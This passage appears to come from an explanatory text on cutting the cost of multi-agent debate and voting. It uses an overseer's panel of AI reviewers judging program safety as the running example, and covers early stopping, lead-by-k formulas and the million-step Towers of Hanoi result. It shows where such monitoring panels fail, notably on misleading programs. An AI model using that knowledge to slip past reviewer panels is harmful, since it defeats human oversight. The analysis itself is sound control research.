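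Much larger token savings are possible when agents stay silent unless they disagree. In *S²-MAD* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a script extracts the answer from each message and discards the message if the receiving agent already holds or has already seen that answer. An agent that receives nothing new does not respond, and the discussion ends when all the groups' summaries agree. The largest reduction in tokens on each of five benchmarks was between 83.6% and 94.5% compared with full discussion, with an accuracy loss of less than 2%.

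Stopping the discussion once the agents agree saves computation on questions where they agree early, but it also ends the discussion when they have all made the same mistake.

### Stopping when the vote is decided

An overseer can also use fewer reviewers in a plain majority vote by asking them one at a time and stopping once the result is settled. In a vote of nine, that happens when five reviewers agree, because the remaining votes can't change the verdict. This takes 5.6 reviewers on average if each is right 90% of the time, and 7.4 if each is right 60% of the time.

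Stopping early saves fewer reviews when the quorum for rejection is low. If two objections from a panel of nine reject a program, the company can stop at the second objection, but it can't safely accept the program until eight agents have approved it. Programs that pass therefore use nearly the full panel.

A more efficient rule drops the fixed group size and stops when one answer leads by k votes. The margin of a vote determines the odds that the winner is right, so a company can choose the margin it needs and stop as soon as it gets there. If agents err independently with accuracy p and there are two possible answers, the leading answer is right with probability

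P = p^k / [p^k + (1 − p)^k],

and the average number of votes is

k × (2P − 1) / (2p − 1).

If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, a fixed majority vote needs 13 reviewers to reach 99% reliability. Collecting votes one at a time until one answer leads by four gives 99.6% reliability and takes 6.6 votes on average. If each reviewer is right 60% of the time, the fixed vote needs 133 reviewers, while stopping at a lead of twelve gives 99.2% reliability and takes 59 votes on average.

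This rule also fails on misleading programs. Suppose the company uses the reviewer that is right 95% of the time on half of all programs and 45% of the time on the rest, and stops at a lead of three. On the easy half, the verdict is almost always right and takes an average of 3.3 votes. On the misleading half, it takes an average of 8.8 votes and is right only 35% of the time. Overall accuracy is 67.7%, below the 70% of a single reviewer, and 72% of the votes go to the programs on which voting does harm. It would help to cap the number of votes and pass programs that reach the cap to a person, because a vote that stays close for long is a sign that the reviewers are little better or worse than chance.

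### Votes per step in a long task

Some tasks fail if any one of many steps goes wrong. An agent that is right 90% of the time per step completes 100 steps without error about once in 38,000 attempts. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, apply lead-by-k voting to every step. For a task of s steps and a target probability t of finishing without any error, the required lead is

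k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln[(1 − p) / p],

rounded up to a whole number. The table uses p = 0.9 and a target of 95%.

| Steps | Lead needed | Average votes per step | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 6.2 | about 6,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 10.0 | about 10 million |

The votes needed per step grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. At this accuracy, requiring a lead of one more vote makes an error nine times less likely, so a task can be nine times as long with the same overall reliability. Multiplying the number of steps by a million raises the votes per step only about fourfold.

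The agents have to vote on small pieces of the task, because if they vote on m steps at a time, an answer counts as right only if all m steps are right, and right answers become rarer as m grows. If each step has probability p of being right, the cost rises by a factor of about 1 / p^(m − 1). At p = 0.9, voting on ten steps at a time costs 2.6 times as much as voting on each step separately, and voting on a hundred costs about 34,000 times as much.

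Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent received the current position, the previous move and a strategy that always works, and returned one move and the resulting position. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, completed every move correctly with a lead of three. By the formula, a lead of three meets the 95% target if fewer than about 0.36% of answers are wrong.

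The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Most steps fit this assumption closely enough. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. But some steps were much harder for the model than others, for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. To reduce repeated mistakes, the researchers discarded badly formatted answers and answers longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter answers.

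If the model had been more likely to choose a wrong move than the right one at even a single step, the whole run would probably have failed, and requiring a larger lead would have made failure more likely. The puzzle has few steps like this because the prompt contains a complete strategy. A reviewer judging whether a program is safe has no complete strategy to follow, and nobody has yet shown that the judgment can be divided into steps that a small model nearly always gets right.
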